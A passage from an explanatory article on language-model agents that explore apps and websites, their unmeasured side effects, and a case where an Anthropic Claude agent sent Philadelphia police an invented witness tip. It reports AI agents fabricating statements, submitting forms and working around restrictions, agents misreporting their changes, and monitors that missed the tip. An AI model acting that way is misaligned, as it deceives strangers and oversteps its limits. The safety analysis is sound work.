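4. If the app is still on the same kind of screen, it also marks the action as ineffective.

Exploration ends when everything on the list has been explored. In the experiments, each tool had two hours per app. The 20 test apps were Gmail and 19 open-source apps, including a contacts app and a text-messaging app. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of each app's activities that each tool reached. An activity is a part of an Android app that provides a screen, such as an inbox.

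| Explorer | How it chooses taps | Activities reached | Model cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | By judgement | 66.7% | None |
| LLM-Explorer | At random from its list | 64.6% | $0.11 |
| DroidAgent | A model plans and chooses | 60.1% | $16.31 |
| DroidBot | Depth-first search | 48.7% | None |
| Monkey | At random | 31.2% | None |
| GPTDroid | A model chooses each tap | 28.6% | $1.07 |

The list limits some side effects by preventing repeats. Once LLM-Explorer has tapped one contact, it has no reason to tap the other 200.

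But this may be the worst way to divide the work for people outside the test. LLM-Explorer chooses at random whether to press Send, and uses a language model to make the message fit to send. In the contacts app, the model filled in a realistic name, phone number, email and postal address. LLM-Explorer queried the model about 157 times per app, over roughly 1,400 steps, but never to check whether a tap was a good idea.

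The "ineffective" mark is also an unreliable record of what a button does. When LLM-Explorer decides whether two screens are the same kind, it ignores their text and whether a box is ticked. If ticking a box turns on message forwarding and changes nothing else on the screen, LLM-Explorer may record that the tap had no effect, even though the phone now forwards messages. This hardly matters for coverage, but it would mislead an agent that later relied on the record.

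LLM-Explorer also goes back when a tap opens another app. This rule is meant to keep exploration focused, but it also keeps LLM-Explorer away from other apps' buttons. In the contacts app, the dial pad belonged to a separate dialler, so LLM-Explorer left it at once. The rule protects less than Monkey's allowlist, which stops the other app from opening at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest letting the explorer continue into other apps to reach more screens, which would remove this protection.

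### GraphDroid: handing the long tasks to an agent

*GraphDroid* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) brought these ideas back to testing. It begins with DroidBot's depth-first search, which follows one path before backing up to try another, but stays within three actions of the opening screen. It sorts the screens it finds into clusters of up to 20 and shows the screenshots in each cluster to a language model, which suggests features to try. The search continues while the model works.

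About 59% of the suggestions need one step, and the search handles those. GraphDroid gives the rest to UI-TARS, a language-model agent that can carry out multi-step tasks such as creating a calendar event with a title, a date and a colour.

The prompt gives top priority to reaching new pages, including by getting through permission dialogs and mandatory forms. That makes sense for finding faults, but it treats dialogs and forms as obstacles when they are often the last step before an action affects someone else.

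GraphDroid reached 36.9% of the activities in 41 apps and found 19 faults, while LLM-Explorer reached 26.4%. LLM-Explorer had scored much better in its own study. It probably did worse here because the 41 apps included ten large commercial ones, where even GraphDroid reached only 10% of activities.

On Quora, a question-and-answer website, GraphDroid succeeded in reaching screens that appear only after a user submits a question. It therefore apparently posted at least one question that strangers could have spent time answering. The paper doesn't include what account it used or whether anyone removed the question. A competing tool, LLMDroid, pressed "Ask a Question" but repeatedly stopped partway through, and had not submitted a question after ten hours.

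### Training a model to explore

In all these systems, the developers wrote the rules for exploring. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, instead trained models to explore well. They used three text-based simulated worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game.

They score exploration by the share of checkpoints that the agent reaches:

```
score = checkpoints reached / all checkpoints
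```

A checkpoint is a place, an object or an action that works. The agent gets credit for an action only after carrying it out successfully, so noticing that a drawer has a handle isn't enough.

During training, the model explores the same world eight times. Each attempt is then compared with the others:

```
advantage = (score - group average) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes the behaviour in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. The formula works well for a simulated kitchen, but it could cause trouble in a real app. Suppose a messaging app has 20 checkpoints, one of which is sending a message. Four attempts reach 14 checkpoints, and the other four reach the same 14 and also send a message. The scores are 0.70 and 0.75, with an average of 0.725 and a standard deviation of 0.025, so the attempts that send a message get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1.

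If four attempts had reached 2 checkpoints and the other four 18, the advantages would also have been −1 and +1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. When the attempts are otherwise alike, one press on Send earns as strong a reward as exploring most of the app would in a more varied group. The formula has no term for side effects that could offset that reward.

The prompt encourages the same behavior by telling the agent to execute an action instead of assuming what it does, and to keep track of which actions are irreversible. In an email account, an agent that followed this literally would learn that it can't recall a sent message only after sending one. Ye and colleagues recommend permission controls, monitoring and human oversight for real deployments, but their experiments didn't need them.

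Their results give developers good reasons to want models that explore better. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, only to complete tasks reduced its average exploration score from 28.5% to 18.8%. In one example, a model trained this way looked around a bedroom once and then ended its exploration. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model from 2025, scored 89.5% with no special training. Qwen3-4B's task success rate rose by 8.6 percentage points when it used notes from Opus, but fell slightly when it used notes from the weaker open models.

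Mixing one exploration attempt with every five task attempts during training also raised Qwen3-4B's average success from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% if the model explored before starting the task. So developers will probably train more agents this way, including agents for real apps.

### What the papers say about safeguards

| System | Safeguards described for exploration |
|---|---|
| DroidBot-GPT | None (it acts only on the user's task) |
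| AutoDroid | A saved copy of the test phone that researchers can restore |
| AppAgent | None |
| LLM-Explorer | None, apart from leaving other apps to stay focused |
| GraphDroid | None |
| *Look Before You Leap* | Simulated worlds with no outsiders |

The researchers may have taken precautions they didn't write down, but anyone who copies a method from its paper will copy only the precautions described there.

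When AutoDroid carries out a user's task, it asks the user to approve any action that seems risky. To identify these actions, it prompts the model to judge whether an action would change the user's data or a server, and it checks the screen for words such as "warning". Wen and colleagues don't describe any such check for the random clicks AutoDroid makes beforehand to explore the app. AutoDroid could therefore delete every event in a calendar while exploring, although it would ask the user before doing so as part of a task. This does no lasting harm on a test phone that researchers can restore, but it could on someone's own phone.

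The check could easily come earlier. LLM-Explorer already sends each new kind of screen to a model to group its items. In the same query, the model could flag items that might affect another person or destroy data, and the explorer could leave those off its list. This would require no extra queries, and the explorer could still record where the buttons are.

Two papers from September 2026 describe taking more care. One of them, *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors*, reports using controlled devices and test accounts, and warns that an agent's mistakes can change an app's state.

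Lee and colleagues went further and limited what the agent tried. As a comparison for their own method, they had an agent explore each app and write a guide to it. The agent had three tasks: look around the app, change one safe and reversible setting, and create, edit and delete an item. It put a unique label in the item's name so that nobody would mistake the item for the user's own data. The guide also listed controls that save, send, share, buy or delete.

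The label is a particularly good idea because, if a run stops halfway, an engineer can search for it and delete what the agent left behind. The setting may stay changed, because the agent is told to change it and check the new value but not to change it back. Nothing enforces any of these instructions to the agent.

The guides didn't improve the agent's work. It completed 71.4% of 335 tasks with them and 74.7% without. Lee and colleagues didn't test careless exploration for comparison, and results varied by a few points between runs, so these figures don't show that careful exploration produces worse notes. One possible reason the guides didn't help is that a model from 2026 already knows how common apps work. If so, a developer could avoid the risk of exploring those apps by having the agent explore only unfamiliar software.

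### Back is not undo

AppAgent presses Back when it lands on a page that seems irrelevant, such as an advert. This is fine for getting out of a page, but Back doesn't reverse what the agent did to get there, and sometimes it makes a change permanent:

| What the agent did | What Back typically does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an advert | Returns to the app | A visit that the advertiser may have to pay for |
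| Turned on a setting | Leaves the settings page | The new setting |
| Sent a message | Returns to the list of chats | The message |
| Started a call | Hides the call screen | The call |
| Edited a note | Saves the note and closes it, in many apps | The edit |

Back is most useful before the final step. An agent that goes back from a payment form has usually bought nothing, though the app may keep a draft or a full basket. After the final step, Back can do harm. It may return the agent to a form that is still filled in, and if the agent treats going back as cancelling the order, it may place the order again.

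The mistake can also be hard to see in the agent's notes. AppAgent learns by comparing the screens before and after an action. If tapping Send closes the message and shows the inbox, an agent that describes only what it sees could record that Send returns to the inbox and miss that it also sends the message.

After an unwanted step, the agent should look for the action that reverses it, such as cancelling the order or turning the setting off. It should then check the result somewhere the change would show, such as the list of orders. If it can't find a way to reverse the step, it should stop and tell a person. The worst choice is to carry on from the previous screen as if nothing had happened, which is what an explorer will do if it uses Back only to navigate.

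### Is a model safer than a random tester?

A model can be much safer than Monkey when a single tap could cause an accident, because it can read a button's label first. It may also need far fewer taps. AppAgent stopped after at most 40 steps, while a Monkey run often has thousands, each of which could land on the wrong button.

This advantage depends on the model choosing the taps. AutoDroid and LLM-Explorer choose them at random during exploration, so the model's ability to read a label offers no protection.

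A model exploring an app is more dangerous when the app has forms, because it can often fill them in well enough to proceed. Cui, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Mobile GUI Text Input Generation*, tested nine models on pages that required text input, taken from 115 Android apps. Given a short description of each page, the models wrote text that got them to the next page 71.4% of the time on average.

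When the researchers then added model-written text to DroidBot, it explored 36% more pages with depth-first search and 26% more with breadth-first search, which tries everything on one page before going deeper. DroidBot still chose the taps, so the gain came from the text. The researchers didn't count how many of the completed forms went to another person, but some of the extra pages in an experiment like this could be confirmations that a form was submitted.

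A language model can make more real submissions than a random tester because its text is more often valid, but telling it not to submit can more than offset this. Suppose a random tester presses Submit ten times per run, and its text is valid one time in 100. It makes 0.1 real submissions per run on average. A model that presses Submit once per run, with text that is valid 71% of the time, averages 0.71, or about seven times as many. If the developer tells the model not to submit anything and it obeys 95% of the time, its average falls to about 0.04, less than half the random tester's.

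Agents can also finish long sequences that random testers rarely complete, as GraphDroid did on Quora.

So a model is probably the more dangerous explorer by default, at least in apps with accounts and forms. It is safer only if it chooses the taps itself and has a rule against harmful ones. In LLM-Explorer, the model doesn't choose the taps. In AppAgent it does, but the paper doesn't describe a rule against harmful ones.

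### The missing count

The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, because none of these studies counts the messages sent, posts published or settings left changed during exploration. They report coverage, completed tasks, faults and cost.

The closest figures on harm come from agents doing other work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits in which AI agents damaged or leaked files. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. In 11%, the agent gave a false account of what had happened, which is a good reason not to rely on an explorer's own list of its changes. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often an explorer causes harm.

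MobileGym's before-and-after comparison, designed for tasks, could also measure the lasting changes an agent makes while exploring. A researcher could run Monkey (a random tester), LLM-Explorer and an agent like AppAgent in the same apps, and stop each one when it had found a set number of screens. The fairest measure would be the number of lasting changes per new screen. Counting changes per tap would make Monkey look safe because so many of its taps do nothing.

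## The false police tip of July 2026: an exploration agent on the open web

The studies of exploration agents don't count the messages that reached strangers, but Anthropic has described one such message in detail. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, collects cases in which the company's Claude models did things on real websites that nobody at Anthropic had intended. In one, an agent trying out randomly selected webpages sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder.

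### What the agent sent

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. According to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026), its job was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". For each page, it had to think of something a visitor might do there and then do it. No user had asked for these tasks, so this was a form of exploration, although Anthropic ran it as a test.

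Late on Saturday 18 July, the agent reached a page on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com that described one killing and included a tip form. Philadelphia police launched the site to gather tips about open homicide cases, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the opening of the agent's message: "I may have information regarding this case". The agent then claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" around a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

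Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account at length, mentions two oddities. The website gave no description of the killer, and the agent left the name and contact fields empty, so the police had no way to get in touch. An investigator who noticed these might have doubted the tip. But frightened witnesses also leave out their names, and a real witness might remember a description from the news.

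### How the tip got past the instructions

Anthropic had given the agent a list of things it must never do. The tip broke none of the first four rules, and it arguably didn't break the fifth:

| The agent must never | Why the rule didn't stop the tip |
|---|---|
| Log in | The form worked without a login |
| Create an account | The form didn't need one |
| Enter personal data | The agent left the name and contact fields empty |
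| Make a purchase | Sending a tip is free |
| Submit anything destructive | The tip added a record and deleted nothing |

In Anthropic's words, the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The agent probably got from the instructions to the tip like this:

1. The random selection produced a page about an unsolved murder.
2. The agent needed a task that suited the page. The page asked visitors for information, so sending a tip was an obvious choice.
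3. The form needed a message, but the agent knew nothing about the murder. It made up a sighting and took the street name from the page.
4. It left out a name and contact details, which kept it within the rule on personal data.
5. It submitted the form. Its job was to perform the task, and no rule told it to stop before the last step.

Only the fifth rule might have covered the tip, depending on what "destructive" means. A false tip can waste an investigator's time and raise a family's hopes, but a developer who writes "destructive" is probably thinking of deleted files and cancelled accounts. The Model Context Protocol also uses the word in that narrower sense, but it has a separate hint for contact with outside people or systems, which Anthropic's list lacked.

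Anthropic believes Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view. This is plausible, because a tester should type made-up text into a practice form. The text became a false statement to the police because the form was real and none of the five rules required the agent to consider who would read it.

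A ban on all form submissions would have covered the tip, but it would also have ruled out many harmless tasks, because a search box is usually a form too. A better rule would be to submit nothing that another person might read or act on. The agent could still search a library catalogue, and it could fill in a tip form but not submit it.

Even a well-written rule may not be enough. The report's other cases, some involving much more capable models, include running commands on outside servers, reaching data protected by fees or access tokens, and submitting forms to a government website instead of stopping beforehand. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits more clearly. But vague tasks come up every day in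 real use, so the company also relies on training and on classifiers, programs that check for bad actions.

### Eighty-one days

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | The agent submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

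Anthropic's report says the company shared the finding with the police on 8 October. Bot Mutiny says that Anthropic notified the department on 7 October and met with it the next day, so the two dates may refer to different conversations.

The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then searched the site's records and found it marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

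The department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also reports that officials criticised the delay. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, which it says it did as soon as its technical review was complete.

The delay did not harm the murder investigation, because the tip was in a spam folder the whole time. But Anthropic couldn't have known that on 28 September. If an officer had taken the tip seriously in July, the false sighting would have been in the case file for nearly 12 weeks. Nine days is a long time to check technical details before warning the only organisation that could remove the tip from a live case. A short call on the first day would have been better.

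### Was the impact minimal?

Anthropic says that the cases it has identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. This seems to describe the result of the police tip accurately. The police saw no sign of a breach, but they had to spend some time finding the tip in their records and dealing with the aftermath.

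The result was largely due to the spam mark, though, and none of Anthropic's safeguards contributed to it. Without the mark, a detective might have asked people on the street about a witness who didn't exist. The tip described no suspect, so it was too vague to cause the worst outcome, but an agent that invents a sighting could just as easily invent details such as a red jacket or part of a number plate.

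The police objected to false tips in general as well as to the effects of this one. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families", the department said, and it asked technology companies to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases in the report to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The police tip doesn't fit this description well, because the agent met no obstacle and completed its task by doing something the instructions allowed. Training a model to stop when something blocks it probably wouldn't have prevented the tip. The model would need training to notice when completing a permitted task will mislead someone.

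### Turning off the internet

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company said access would stay off until it had confirmed that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others.

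This measure is blunt but reasonable, given that Anthropic took 72 days to notice a false statement to the police. It protects strangers from the evaluations even if no one has identified every dangerous form. However, Anthropic learns less about how its models behave on live sites, where its customers will use them.

The suspension also covers only evaluations, and one of the other cases happened during a researcher's own statistics project. Anthropic is moving its internal agents to "centrally managed infrastructure with strong containment" to address that kind of use. It is also changing its training, but acknowledges that training alone isn't yet enough.

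Most of what outsiders know about the agent's instructions comes from Anthropic. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that works on AI oversight, welcomed the company's decision to disclose the cases, but said the cases showed why independent verification is needed.

### A silent call and a plausible lie

The police tip resembles the 911 call from Android's device lab. Nobody had told either explorer to contact a public service. Both did so because the phone could place calls, the agent's browser could send forms, and nobody had prevented them from using these channels to reach one.

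Scale made both accidents more likely. Suppose one webpage in 20,000 has a form that goes to the police or another emergency service. An agent that visits 100 random pages has about a 0.5% chance of finding one. An agent that visits 100,000 will find five on average and has a 99% chance of finding at least one. A developer who watched the first hundred runs would probably see nothing wrong.

Monkey presses keys at random, so its call gave the operator no false information. If it had reached the tip form, it would have typed gibberish, which a reader could dismiss in a second. Claude wrote a grammatical statement that was relevant to the case and mentioned a real street, and a careful reader might have needed much longer to reject it.

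The call was more disruptive at the time, because an operator had to answer it, but it was also much easier to detect. An engineer walked into the lab and heard a voice. Submitting a web form usually brings up a short confirmation page, which only the agent sees and which it takes to mean that the task has succeeded.

### Which safeguards would have stopped it

App testers have developed six main kinds of safeguard that might apply here:

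| Safeguard | Effect on the tip |
|---|---|
| Reset | Nothing |
| Test flag | Nothing, unless the police site checked for it |
| Allowlist | Stops it, if someone has vetted the sites |
| Action filter | Stops it, if the filter covers messages to other people |
| Isolation | Stops it |
| Live monitoring | Stops it if the monitor can block actions, or shortens the delay if it only raises an alarm |

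**Reset.** Wiping the agent's browser or computer would not have removed the tip, because it was on the police department's side. A careless reset could also have deleted the record of the run, without which Anthropic would have had little chance of finding the tip.

**Test flag.** A test flag would have helped only if the police site had checked for it and discarded the tip.

A flag for human readers would have been more useful, such as "Automated test by Anthropic, please ignore" and an email address at the start of the message. The police would still have received an unwanted message, but it would not have been false, and anyone who read it could have contacted the company in July. The flag might not have shortened the delay in this case, because the message went to spam and apparently nobody read it.

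A list of approved sites, or allowlist, would have stopped the tip if someone had checked where each site's forms sent their submissions. But the agent's job was to try randomly selected pages, and a person can't vet the whole web in advance. A workable compromise would be to vet a few thousand sites and select pages at random from those.

A blocklist is easier to write but much less reliable. An obvious rule for American government sites, blocking addresses that end in ".gov", would have missed PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com.

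The action filters that testers usually write, which block buttons by label, would probably have let the tip through. Adding "Submit" and "Send" to the blocked labels would have stopped it if the form's button had one of those labels.

A proxy that passes on only GET requests would have been more dependable. It would have blocked the tip if the form used POST, as such forms normally do, while letting the agent use many search boxes. It would also have blocked some harmless tasks, but that matters little for an agent that visits random pages and has no user waiting for a result.

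A language model could also have judged the action before the agent took it, but its verdict would have depended heavily on the question it was given. If a developer had given it the same five prohibitions, it could easily have approved the tip for the same reasons. A judge using WebGuard's definition of high risk, which covers actions that may reach other people, would probably have stopped the tip, though WebGuard's own trained model missed too many such actions to be reliable.

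An agent working on a saved copy of the page could have filled in and submitted the form without sending anything to the police. The developer would need a stand-in server that accepts any form and replies with a generic thank-you page.

Facebook had to control its own servers to isolate its bots from real users, but a developer can save a public webpage without its owner's help. A saved copy works badly for tasks that depend on the site's server, such as checking whether a hotel has a room available. A saved copy of the tip form would have worked almost as well as the live site. The agent only had to produce and perform an example task, and it would have learned little more from the live site than the wording of the confirmation page.

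A developer could also combine the two by letting the agent read live pages and redirecting every submission to the stand-in. This keeps the pages up to date, but the software must then recognise every request that submits something, including those that sites wrongly send as GET requests.

**Live monitoring.** A monitor that checks each action before it happens could have blocked the tip. One that raises an alarm afterwards could have cut the 72-day delay to a few minutes, and Anthropic could then have warned the police that weekend. An alarm protects the people affected much less, because the tip would still have been sent.

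A fast monitor can still miss behavior it wasn't built to detect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. By that description, the tip would have fallen outside what it watches for, because the agent was supposed to be on the internet and hadn't escaped from anything.

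The company's search of past runs had a similar emphasis. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did). A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The scan found the four break-ins already known to Anthropic and nothing else as serious.

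Anthropic discovered the tip 19 days after publishing those results. The scan may not have included the run, or may have passed over a web form because it was searching for break-ins. Signs of internet access are a poor clue for an agent that browses the web, since they appear in all its transcripts.

A simpler record might have worked better. The agent's software could have logged the address and text of every form the agent submitted, and a program could have searched the log each day for words such as "police", "homicide" and "emergency". This would have taken little work and would probably have found the tip by Monday. The search would miss a harmful form that used none of those words, so a language model should also read the entries.

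Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases in its report in the company's own tests. This is encouraging, but the company already knew what those cases looked like. A better test would run the tools on unfamiliar forms, such as a report to a child-protection office or a request to a crisis line, mixed in with thousands of harmless searches.
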